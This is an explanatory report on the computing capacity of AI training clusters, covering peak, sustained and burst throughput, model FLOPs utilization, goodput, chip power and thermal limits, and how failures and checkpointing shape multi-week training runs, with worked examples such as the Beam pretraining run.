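# Sustained and burst computing capacity for AI training and inference

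## What do peak, sustained and burst capacity mean?

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic those models need. The main kinds are graphics processors (GPUs), many of them from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Large developers connect thousands of these chips into clusters. A cluster's computing capacity is the rate at which it does useful arithmetic, which depends on how long it has to maintain that rate. Peak capacity is the speed on the chips' specification sheet multiplied by the number of chips. Sustained capacity is the average useful throughput that the cluster can maintain over a stated period, including time lost to interruptions. Burst capacity is throughput above the sustained level. A developer can maintain it only for a limited time because it draws on a reserve or displaces other work.

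Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaFLOP-day is a unit of work. It is the amount a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. Some software tools count this as one FLOP, while Epoch AI and most chip specifications count it as two, so mixing the conventions makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

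Developers use these operations for training, in which software adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) as the model processes large amounts of text, and for inference, which is running the trained model to produce output. Both handle text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token. Two are for the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, and four are for the backward pass, in which software works out how to change each parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts. Anyone who knows the number of parameters used per token can therefore convert tokens per second into FLOP/s.

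### Capacity depends on the window

Let W(T) be the greatest amount of useful work that a developer can finish in a window of length T. Capacity over that window is

C(T) = W(T) / T.

A two-week window consists of two one-week windows, and neither can hold more work than the best possible week. Average capacity over two weeks therefore cannot exceed capacity over one. The exception is a cold start, when the saved model and the data must first be loaded. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that this loading took 33 minutes on average on a 504-GPU cluster.

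A job that starts cold gets nothing done in a half-hour window, so its average rate rises at first as the window lengthens and falls only later.

A capacity figure is incomplete without a time window, just as a runner's speed is without a distance. A developer with a three-week deadline needs to know C(21 days), the capacity over a 21-day window, which the specification sheet does not list.

"Useful" also needs a definition. Kramer (2011), in *How to measure useful, sustained performance*, described sustained performance as the useful work a system produces in a given time "on a regular basis", and thought usefulness hard to assess in a simple, general way because communities define it differently. A fairly clear test for training is to count a step as useful if the final model includes its update.

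### The factors behind the work

For a job that keeps the same number of chips throughout,

work = number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU × goodput × time.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic per second that the model requires, as a share of the chips' peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) computes it by multiplying tokens per second by the FLOP required per token, then dividing by the peak. For a whole cluster, the divisor is the combined peak of all the chips, as in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). The peak has to match the number format in use, since chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Developers short of memory sometimes discard intermediate results and compute them again, which keeps the chips busier but doesn't raise MFU because the model doesn't require the repeated arithmetic.

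Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that contribute to the final model. It falls short of 100% mainly because machines fail. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, and after a crash the run resumes from the latest one. The run loses the steps since that checkpoint and the time spent detecting the fault, restarting and reloading.

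Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at an MFU of 35% and a goodput of 90%. At peak, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the month. The run gets 8.2 × 10²⁴, a little under a third of that.

A longer window affects each factor differently. Peak speed doesn't change, because it comes from a specification sheet. The number of chips stays constant if the developer owns and controls the machines, and drops when a loan or rental ends. MFU tends to fall once the window is long enough to include restarts, or slowdowns caused by heat and power limits. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the lab's training of a large language model, gives an MFU of 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over all executed steps, including the slow periods after restarts. Goodput is the most sensitive to the window's length. It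 can be close to 100% over an hour without a crash, but it falls as the window includes failures and levels off once there are enough of them to average out.

Older formulas have no separate term for goodput. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiplied training time, number of cores, peak speed and a utilization rate. Epoch AI still estimates the training compute of many models this way. For one image model, it multiplied 2,500 chip-days by 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This works well enough if the utilization rate and the training time cover the same period. A rate averaged over calendar time already includes outages, so multiplying it by goodput would count them twice.

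Published goodput figures need the same care, because companies define goodput differently, and 90% at one may not be comparable to 90% at another. Reflection AI's run took a while to regain full speed after a restart, and the company counted that slow period against MFU rather than goodput. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) uses "goodput" for the productive work of a whole cluster per unit of time. For a single job, it uses the "effective training time ratio", whose denominator includes time the job spends waiting in a queue. Google's measure is broader still. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) multiplies three shares: how much of the fleet's time goes to jobs that have all their chips at once, how much of that time produces saved progress, and how close the program then comes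 to its ideal speed. The last share measures roughly what MFU measures.

### The supercomputing precedent

Supercomputer users have dealt with the gap between peak and delivered speed for decades. The TOP500 list of the world's fastest publicly known supercomputers gives two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a paper computation and "a sort of 'speed of light'" for the machine. Rmax is the best speed the machine has reached on Linpack, a program that solves a large, dense system of linear equations.

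In TOP500's *June 2026* list (2026), the leading machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2,198 of 2,736 petaFLOP/s, or 80% of its peak. Aurora, in Illinois, reached 1,012 of 1,980, or 51%. TOP500 (2026) reported that the top ten had not changed by November. Rmax is measured, unlike peak, but it comes from one very regular problem on a machine running nothing else. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data, LineShine reached 22 petaFLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak.

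The spread was also wide in the 1990s. At NERSC, a US government computing center, a Cray T3E reached 76.6% of peak on Linpack but averaged 11.6% on seven of the center's major scientific applications. Neither figure accounts for time lost to crashes, maintenance and gaps between jobs. *Evaluating System Effectiveness in High Performance Computing Systems* (Wong, Oliker and colleagues, 1999) proposed multiplying the application figure by a "system effectiveness ratio", measured by running 82 jobs with a shutdown and reboot in the middle. This is close to multiplying MFU by goodput today.

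They reported a ratio of 0.74 for the T3E, but their figures give that result only without the 2,100 seconds for the shutdown and reboot. Their formula includes that time in the denominator, which lowers the ratio to about 0.67.

### Faster machines or more machines

"Burst" has no standard meaning in AI. TechTarget's *Is your compute strategy ready for AI workloads in the cloud?* uses it for computing power that a business rents temporarily, and "sustained" for power that it holds continuously, so model training counts as burst. But "temporarily" doesn't specify a length of time. If a company rents 5,000 chips for a 90-day training run, they are part of its sustained capacity over those 90 days but a burst over a year.

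A surge can come from the same machines doing more work for a while. The chips may run at a higher clock speed until heat or the power supply stops them, or staff may postpone maintenance. In the product formula, this raises MFU or goodput while the number of chips stays the same. In practice, the surge can't exceed the machines' peak capacity.

The other way is to assign more machines to the job, which lets it exceed its original peak capacity. The limit then depends on who else wants the machines. Reflection AI, for instance, gave its main jobs 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack. The other eight ran lower-priority work and served as spares. Moving them to the main job would give it an eighth more chips, if the software could use them, but would leave the rack with no spare when something broke. The job might not run an eighth faster even with the extra chips.

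The distinction between a surge in chip speed and temporary access to extra chips matters for planning because the remedies differ. Better cooling may prolong the surge, but it doesn't let a developer keep borrowed chips for longer.

### How long a reserve lasts

Both sorts of surge fit a simple model. Let r be the baseline rate that a system can hold indefinitely, p the burst rate, and B the reserve, meaning the total extra work that the surge can yield before something runs out. Each hour at the burst rate uses up p − r of the reserve, so the surge lasts

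B / (p − r).

For example, a system with a baseline of 100 units of work an hour, a burst rate of 150 and a reserve of 1,200 units can sustain a burst for 24 hours, using 50 units of reserve an hour. In that day it does 3,600 units of work instead of 2,400, then returns to the baseline. After a week it has done 18,000 units instead of 16,800, a gain of about 7%. After 30 days it has done 73,200 instead of 72,000, a gain of under 2%. Multiplying the burst rate by 30 days would give 108,000 units, nearly 50% more than the system can actually do.

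For windows longer than the surge, capacity is r + B/T, which doesn't depend on the burst rate. A system that surged at 200 units an hour would empty the same reserve in 12 hours, and the week's total would be the same. Over weeks, the gain depends on the size of the reserve relative to ordinary output. In the example, the reserve equals 12 hours of baseline work, so that is the most it can add to a month. Raising a 30-day average by 10% would take a reserve equal to three full days of baseline work.

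Cloud companies have sold services on these terms. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, offers disk storage that can exceed its baseline speed by spending credits. *Amazon EBS General Purpose SSD volumes* gives the formula above for how long the credits last. A volume of 100 gibibytes has a baseline of 300 operations a second and can burst to 3,000. Its full balance of 5.4 million credits lasts 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour, and an empty balance takes 18,000 seconds, or five hours, to refill. The newer type of volume holds its full rate indefinitely instead of bursting.

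AWS's burstable servers work similarly. AWS's *Key concepts for burstable performance instances* defines one credit as a minute of one virtual processor at full speed. The t3.large model has two virtual processors, earns 36 credits an hour and can store 864. At full speed it uses 120 an hour, a net loss of 84, so a full balance lasts a little over ten hours. The balance grows again only when the server runs below its baseline of 30%.

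A reserve that refills only while the system runs below its baseline moves work from one time to another without increasing the total done in the long run, whereas a reserve that comes from outside, such as a budget for renting extra machines, does increase it. AWS also sells a mode in which a server can keep running above its baseline after its credits run out. Overuse has to be measured over some period, and AWS uses 24 hours, charging extra if average use in that time is above the baseline.

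### Two hard cases

Suppose a team has 4,000 chips and borrows 2,000 more for two weeks from another team in the same company. The borrowing team gets a burst of 50% in chips, which averages about 8% over a 90-day quarter. The company's capacity doesn't change, because the lending team has 2,000 fewer chips. If those chips would otherwise have been idle, the company gets more work done, but its capacity is still the same, because capacity is the most work it could do, and that already counted those chips. A capacity figure should therefore come with a statement of whose capacity it is, as well as the period it covers.

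The loan has a drawback when it interrupts a running job, because that job later has to restart from its last checkpoint. Wongpanich and colleagues found that Google's scheduler tends to spare the very largest jobs, because their start-up overhead is so high, and evicts medium-sized ones.

Lending also makes goodput harder to interpret. During Reflection AI's 21.9-day pretraining run, the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and it reported a goodput of 77.0% with those days included. Without them, the figure would be about 83%, if the 77.0% refers to the full 21.9 days. The lower figure is the right one for working out when the model was finished, but the higher one is better for estimating what the cluster could do for a developer that did not lend it.

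The other case is a run that speeds up by skipping checkpoints. Saving can make the chips pause, so fewer saves mean more steps per hour. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes the trade-off: a longer interval between checkpoints reduces the time spent saving but increases the expected loss per failure, which is half the interval. With 16,000 GPUs and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, *Checkmate* (2025) puts the average loss at 4,096 GPU-hours per failure.

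If each save stops the run for one minute and failures occur at random, once every eight hours on average, saving about every 31 minutes minimizes the total time lost. A team that skips all saves for eight hours gains roughly 15 minutes of computing but has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If a failure does happen in that time, the first one destroys a little over three hours of work on average.

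On these numbers, skipping even a single save gains one minute but adds two minutes of expected losses. The speed-up can look like spare capacity because most of the time nothing breaks and the team comes out ahead. Wongpanich and colleagues don't count work done between the last checkpoint and a failure, so the extra steps become useful work only when a later save succeeds. Skipping saves helps on average only if the team was saving too often to begin with, and in that case saving less often would also raise its sustained capacity.

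## Why do AI chips run below their advertised speed?

A chip's advertised speed is its number of arithmetic units, multiplied by the operations each unit completes per clock cycle and the highest clock frequency the maker allows. The clock is the signal that synchronizes the chip's circuits. Under heavy workloads, power and heat usually keep the clock frequency below its maximum. Some units also sit idle part of the time because data reaches them too slowly or other steps delay them.

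### How makers compute the figure

AMD's MI355X, a data-center GPU, has 256 compute units and a maximum clock of 2.4 GHz. According to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X*, each unit performs 8,192 FLOP per cycle on 8-bit numbers. The peak is therefore

256 × 8,192 × 2.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s,

or 5 petaFLOP/s, which is the figure AMD advertises.

The advertised number of processing units already allows for manufacturing defects. Nvidia's H100 design has 144 units, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on because few chips leave the factory without a flaw. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* that only 120 of those 132 could work at once when their program grouped the units in fours or eights to share data.

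The advertised figure also depends on the number format. The MI355X has a peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, 5 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 10 in the 4-bit format FP4. Makers can double a figure again by assuming "structured sparsity", in which two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. The chip can skip those zeros, and makers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. With sparsity, AMD lists the MI355X at 5 petaFLOP/s in BF16. Most models don't have zeros in that pattern, so the figure without sparsity is the right one for estimating what a developer can run.

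Even a chip's maximum clock speed depends partly on how much power its maker lets it draw. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists three versions of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU at 1,750, 2,250 and 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16. Nvidia limited the slowest version to 700 watts so that it would fit existing servers.

### Why power limits the clock

Each time a bit in a circuit changes between 0 and 1, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. The energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, give the power that goes into switching as

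P = α × V² × f,

where α measures how much of the circuitry switches, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A faster clock leaves the transistors less time to switch, so they need a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency, and a clock 10% faster takes about 33% more power.

By the same rule, small power cuts slow the chip only slightly. Cutting power by 20% lowers the clock speed by only about 7%, because the cube root of 0.8 is 0.93. This approximation assumes that all of the power goes into switching and that the voltage can keep falling along with the clock. If 100 watts of a 700-watt chip's power stayed fixed, a 20% cut in the total would lower the clock speed by 8.5%. Once the voltage can't go any lower, power falls only in proportion to the clock speed, so a 20% power cut lowers it by 20%.

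Kuruppu and colleagues' measurements of Tenstorrent's Wormhole accelerator show how inaccurate the cube rule can be. In its high-precision mode, the chip reached its 85-watt limit with 32 of its 64 cores busy. With all 64 busy, each core had about half as much power. The cube rule predicts that the clock would run at 79% of its normal speed, but the clock fell to 57%, closer to the 50% that a constant voltage would give. The extra 32 cores added almost nothing to the chip's output.

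Large cuts to a chip's power limit can slow it much more than the cube rule predicts. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that lowering the limit on Blackwell GPUs from 400 to 300 watts cut their throughput by a factor of 3.1 in one test, compared with the 9% loss expected under the rule. The rule is most reliable for small changes near a chip's normal operating speed.

An AI chip lowers its voltage and clock frequency as its power use nears the limit, and raises them when there is power to spare. When Nvidia calculated the peak of its A100 for the Linpack benchmark, it used 1,305 MHz, the clock the chip could hold at its power limit while running that program, rather than the maximum of 1,410 MHz. By the cube rule, holding the maximum would have taken about a quarter more power. The supercomputer maker HPE Cray used the A100's base clock of 1,095 MHz, which lowered the calculated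 peak and made its machines appear to come closer to it. Percentages of peak are therefore only roughly comparable between supercomputers.

### The data changes the speed

Two calculations of the same size can run at different speeds because their numbers differ. In *H100 PCIe hgemm cannot reach peak performance*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user got about 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s from an H100 that Nvidia rates at 756 × 10¹². The chip was drawing 350 watts and running at 1 GHz. When the user filled the matrices with zeros, it ran at 1.75 GHz and exceeded 700 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Multiplying zeros switches few bits, so α is small and the chip can run at a faster clock within its power limit. The temperature was only about 60 °C in the slower test, which suggests that power, not heat, was the limit.

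Controlled experiments support this one user's report. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, by Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, found that changing the values in a matrix, but not its size, can noticeably change a GPU's power use. In *ZYFA*, Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on clock speed by running the same FP8 multiplication across a whole MI355X and changing only the numbers. The clock ran at 2.34 GHz when the numbers stayed constant, 2.07 GHz when they changed with every instruction, and 1.91 to 1.97 GHz when the bits were random.

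The chip never reached its 1,400-watt limit in these tests. The monitoring software indicated that a fast-acting limit on electric current was slowing it instead, so a chip can slow down even when its measured power is below its limit.

Better software can run into the same limit. Anthony and colleagues compared two programs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. One took 2,470 clock cycles for a block of work and ran at 2.35 GHz. The other took 2,051 cycles but ran at 1.95 GHz. Both therefore took about 1,050 nanoseconds, because the lower clock speed canceled the saving in cycles.

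Kuruppu and colleagues changed an attention program for the H100 so that it moved less data around the chip. The arithmetic units were no busier than before, but the power saved allowed a faster clock, which raised throughput by up to 3%.

### Maximum achievable speed

Because of these effects, AMD publishes more than one kind of figure. *Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's engineering blog, distinguishes peak FLOPs, the theoretical maximum, from max-achievable FLOPs, the highest sustained throughput found by testing matrix multiplications of many sizes. Delivered FLOPs are what a particular piece of software gets. In October 2026 Sander added "typical attained FLOPs", an average over a set of multiplications chosen before the test so that the best case isn't presented as ordinary performance.

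Anthony and colleagues' sustained tests on the MI355X give a good idea of the first gap. The tests ran only matrix multiplications for about 2.5 seconds, changing the numbers at every instruction.

| Number format | Advertised peak (petaFLOP/s) | Sustained (petaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.5 | 1.99 | 80% |
| FP8 | 5.0 | 4.60 | 92% |
| FP4 | 10 | 7.86 | 79% |

The chip completed its full number of operations per cycle in every run, so the whole shortfall came from the clock.

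Real programs do less well than pure matrix multiplication because they also do other kinds of work. AMD's attention software reached 49% of the BF16 peak and 39% of the FP8 peak, so switching to FP8 made it about 1.6 times as fast instead of twice. Attention also needs exponentials, which run on separate circuits that FP8 doesn't speed up. For one block of work, FP8 cuts the matrix multiplication from 2,048 cycles to 1,024, while the other work rises from 768 to 896. A program has to overlap the two almost perfectly to keep the matrix circuits busy. In AMD's FP8 software, those circuits were idle for 32% of cycles while the exponentials ran.

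MFU divides a training run's computing speed by the chips' advertised peak. A BF16 run with an MFU of 40% on MI355X chips would therefore be getting about half of what the chips can sustain, and better software could not bring its MFU near 100%.

### Heat and differences between chips

Chips also slow down to avoid overheating. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports the speeds of four GPUs in Amazon's training clusters. The two at 50 °C and 60 °C ran at 1.93 GHz, one at 69 °C ran at 1.78 GHz, and one at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz, 28% slower than the first two. These were different chips, so heat may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern suggests a threshold somewhere above 60 °C rather than a steady decline.

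Temperatures differ even within a single server. Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, trained models on servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each. Air flows through these servers from front to back, so the rear GPUs receive air that the front ones have already warmed. The rear GPUs were up to 27% hotter than the front ones and slowed down more, and the imbalance lasted throughout training.

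Kurzynski and colleagues ran identical work on eight AMD MI300X GPUs in one server. The hottest GPU was about 16% hotter than the coolest, and the fastest ran at a 6% higher clock speed than the slowest. The slowest GPU was only the second hottest, so temperature wasn't the only cause of the differences in speed.

These differences matter because the chips in a training job usually exchange results at every step, and none can finish the step until the slowest has done its part. If one GPU in eight is 6% slower, the average speed of the eight falls by less than 1%, but the job can lose close to 6%. Larger jobs are also more likely to include a slow chip. If one chip in 1,000 is slow, independently of the others, a job with 5,000 chips has a 99% chance of including at least one. In an extreme case, a power fault in one of Go and colleagues' servers made its GPUs more than four times slower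 and disrupted the entire training run.

The faster chips can lose time too. Kurzynski and colleagues found that the cooler GPUs started exchanging data early and then had to wait for the hottest. While they waited, their communication software kept running and competed with their calculations, slowing them down.

Operators can recover some of the loss. Kurzynski and colleagues shifted part of the power allowance from the cooler GPUs to the hotter ones, which raised throughput by 3% in one test without using more power overall. Go and colleagues instead gave the cooler GPUs more of the model's layers. This raised efficiency by 4% for a 70-billion-parameter model but lowered it by 7% for a 175-billion-parameter one, where the split between hot and cool chips was more uneven. Such gains last as long as the job does, so they increase sustained rather than burst capacity.

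### When memory is the limit

A faster clock helps little if the arithmetic units are waiting for data. AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* calls work memory-bound when memory limits its speed, and compute-bound when arithmetic does. The MI355X can read 8 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To reach 2.5 petaFLOP/s, it has to perform about 310 operations for every byte it reads.

A chip runs far below its peak speed when it generates text for a single user. For each new token, it reads every parameter the model uses, at two bytes each in BF16, and performs about two operations with each one. This ratio of about one operation per byte limits the chip to 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users together raises the speed because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

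*Where Does the Energy Go?* found that Blackwell GPUs serving one request at a time produced about 48 tokens a second at power limits of 400, 500 and 600 watts, so a burst of clock speed would have done little to increase their output.

### How long a chip can surge

The limits take effect at different speeds. A chip may exceed its rated power for a few milliseconds, which Kurzynski and colleagues describe as standard practice. Under continuous work, its clock settles to a lower level within seconds. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a stress test that ran Nvidia B300 GPUs for eight seconds before taking measurements. The power limit was in force in 99.3% of readings. With very large matrices, the clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell by 15%. Another test in the paper timed only five calculations of 19 to 32 milliseconds each.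 A benchmark that brief can overstate the speed a chip will sustain, and this one was too short to establish whether the chips had reached their power limit.

Heat builds up more slowly. Go and colleagues discarded measurements from the first ten training steps, while temperatures stabilized. If each step took 10 to 17 seconds, as in Amazon's training runs, this period would have lasted about two or three minutes. Faults such as dust and worn fans can slow a chip for weeks. Liu and colleagues found that short tests often missed these slow machines, but tests of one to two hours were enough to find persistent problems.

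In a burst lasting a few seconds, an MI355X that could start at its maximum clock would run about 9% faster than its sustained speed in FP8 and 26% or 27% faster in BF16 and FP4. These are upper bounds, since the current limit may act sooner. A cool chip might gain another 8% until it warms up, judging by the difference between Amazon's GPUs at 60 °C and 69 °C. The H100's much larger jump on matrices of zeros doesn't count as a burst, because multiplying zeros does no useful work.

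Brief bursts of higher speed add very little output, even on a generous estimate. A chip that ran 27% faster for five seconds and 8% faster for the next three minutes would do about 16 seconds' worth of extra work. That adds 0.4% to an hour's output and less than a thousandth of a percent to three weeks'. For any period of an hour or more, a developer should plan on the speed the chip settles to.

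Brief surges in speed are more useful for serving a model to a few users at a time, when the aim is a fast response. Sander notes that the boost clock still matters in this case.

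## How much work does a training cluster deliver over several weeks?

A cluster's chips settle to a steady speed within minutes, but failures and restarts keep the cluster as a whole from holding that speed for weeks. Reflection AI published detailed figures for the pretraining run of its language model Beam. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The run used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days and performed about 14% of the arithmetic possible at their advertised speed.

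### Beam's pretraining run

Reflection AI takes 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s in BF16 as the peak speed of each chip. The whole cluster's peak was therefore 1.38 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which comes to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 21.9 days. MFU averaged 18% over all the steps the cluster executed, and goodput was 77.0%, so the useful work was about

2.6 × 10²⁵ × 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The size of the model gives an independent check. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes

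6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The first estimate is about 8% higher. Rounding in the published percentages could explain roughly a third of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the way the company averaged MFU. If it weighted every step equally to get 18%, that figure is higher than the average over time, because slow steps last longer.

When the run was going well, MFU was 21%. At that rate the cluster would have done 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 21.9 days, about 50% more than it actually did.

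A goodput of 77.0% means that about five of the 21.9 days contributed nothing to the final model. Other work on the cluster accounts for 1.7 of those days, and failures account for the other 3.3. The job recovered 103 times, or about once every 4.7 hours of the time set aside for it. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, shutting the job down and rescheduling it, and 4.2 minutes restarting the training software. At 9.7 minutes each, 103 recoveries would take only 17 hours, about a fifth of the 3.3 days. Repeated steps and a few much longer stoppages must account for most of the rest.

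A restarted job also ran slowly at first. It took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of normal MFU and 50 minutes to regain 95%, so a typical restart took roughly an hour from end to end. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back to full speed. If these slow periods caused the whole drop in MFU from 21% to 18%, each restart lost the equivalent of about 34 minutes of full-speed work, more than three times the median stoppage. On that assumption, the 21.9 days divide roughly as follows.

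| Use of the time | Equivalent days at full speed |
|---|---|
| Other work on the cluster | 1.7 |
| Stoppages and repeated steps | 3.3 |
| Speed lost after restarts | 2.4 |
| Training that went into Beam | 14.5 |

Reflection AI relaunched the job for the last 20% of the steps after tuning its alerts, changing how often it saved checkpoints and improving its detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. These steps took 3.4 days, and at the same pace the whole run would have taken 17 days instead of 21.9. Some of that difference comes from the 1.7 days of other work, and a 3.4-day period can miss the rare, long outages that lower a three-week average.

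MFU also depends on the job. In the next stage of training, which used longer texts, the median MFU fell to 13.7% for sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for 512,000. It fell partly because the company's formula leaves out the core arithmetic of attention, which was about 2% of the total in pretraining but grows with the length of the text.

### Why larger clusters stop more often

Because the chips in a training job usually finish each step together, one failed machine stops them all. If each of N machines fails at random r times a day, the job fails on average every 1 / (N × r) days. Kokolis and colleagues found that this rule fitted jobs of more than 32 GPUs well on two of Meta's research clusters. The less reliable cluster had 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs. They projected that at that rate a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072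 GPUs every 14 minutes.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B was an early public example of the problem. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours, most of them caused by hardware. Meta later had fewer interruptions per server on a cluster twice as large. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of these, most often through GPU memory faults.

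New kinds of chip can be much less reliable. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on "early-life" accelerators, whose faults often had no documented error codes. In the first months, a cluster of more than 1,600 of them had 5.5 disruptions a day.

Dividing by the number of chips makes the runs easier to compare.

| Run | Chips | Hours between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
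|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, in *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 56 | 0.9 |
| Microsoft Research, early months | over 1,600 | 4.3 | up to 3.5 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Meta's later run | about 32,000 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The comparison is rough, because some companies counted recoveries and others counted disruptions or jobs that ended abnormally. Still, the failure rate per chip doesn't rise with cluster size. It varies about tenfold for other reasons and can change quickly on the same machines. Kokolis and colleagues saw the rate on one cluster range from 2.5 to 17.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers within a year, as a faulty driver, a new health check and a few bad network links each caused a spike. A developer planning a run should therefore estimate failures from the cluster's recent record.

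Salpekar and colleagues expect a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes. That matches the failure rate on Meta's less reliable research cluster, while the rate from their own 32,000-GPU job would imply a failure about every 50 minutes. Setting up connections among the GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full restart takes about ten minutes. If the cluster fails every 18 minutes, that leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time, before counting the steps that the job has to repeat. The 32,000-GPU job trained for 95% to 97% of the time. At the same speed per GPU, the 100,000-GPU cluster would do only about 1.4 times as much work, despite being three times as large.

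Their remedy is to avoid stopping the whole cluster. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each of which trained a full copy of the model on different data and regularly shared its results with the others. When they deliberately shut down one group, the other 11 carried on after a pause. Failure and recovery together stopped the cluster for about three minutes. If a failed group takes ten minutes to return, each 18-minute cycle has eight minutes at full strength and seven minutes at eleven-twelfths, so the effective training time is

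(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

The paper's printed formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but its result of 80% is correct. The 80% figure is projected from a single test, so several weeks of real failures could give a different one. The model also trains on less data in steps when a group is missing. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, this caused some fluctuation during training but no lasting loss of quality.

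### Estimating the loss

Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a job makes new progress. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, calculate it for Meta's recommendation models as

1 − (start-up time + number of failures × recovery time) / total time,

where the recovery time includes repeating lost steps. Start-up matters mainly for short jobs. A 51-minute start takes up 34% of a job that lasts two and a half hours, but only 0.2% of a three-week run. Over several weeks, the loss depends almost entirely on failures.

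To predict the loss before a run, a developer can use a formula from Kokolis and colleagues. Let M be the mean time between failures, u the time to restart, Δ the time between checkpoints and w the time for which each save stops training. For a long job that doesn't have to wait in a queue,

effective training time ≈ [1 − (u + Δ/2) / M] / (1 + w/Δ).

The numerator accounts for restarts and repeated steps, and the denominator accounts for the time spent saving. The formula works when the loss per failure is much smaller than the time between failures. In simulations it was accurate to within about 5%, even for jobs on 8,000 GPUs. The interval between saves that loses the least time is approximately √(2wM).

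The formula gives these results for a cluster that fails every five hours on average, takes ten minutes to restart, and stops for one minute at each save.

| Case | Checkpoint interval | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints | 60 minutes | 85% |
| Best interval | 24 minutes | 89% |
| Faults take 30 minutes longer to find | 24 minutes | 79% |
| Cluster twice as large | 17 minutes | 83% |
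| Each save stops training for only 5 seconds | 7 minutes | 94% |

The restart time in the formula has to be a mean. Beam's median recovery took 9.7 minutes, but its average loss per failure, including repeated steps and long outages, was about 47 minutes, so a forecast based on the median would have greatly underestimated the lost time. The formula also leaves out the slow period after a restart, which a developer has to account for by using a lower MFU or a longer restart time.

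On a small cluster, the checkpoint interval makes little difference. *From Detection to Recovery* describes how five companies trained the Solar Open model on 60 servers with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. A save took about 18 seconds and failures came 56 hours apart, so the best interval was 45 minutes. For most of the run the operators saved every 134 minutes, yet saving and repeated steps together took 2.2% of the time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. The average failure destroyed 59 minutes of work, close to the half interval assumed in the formula.

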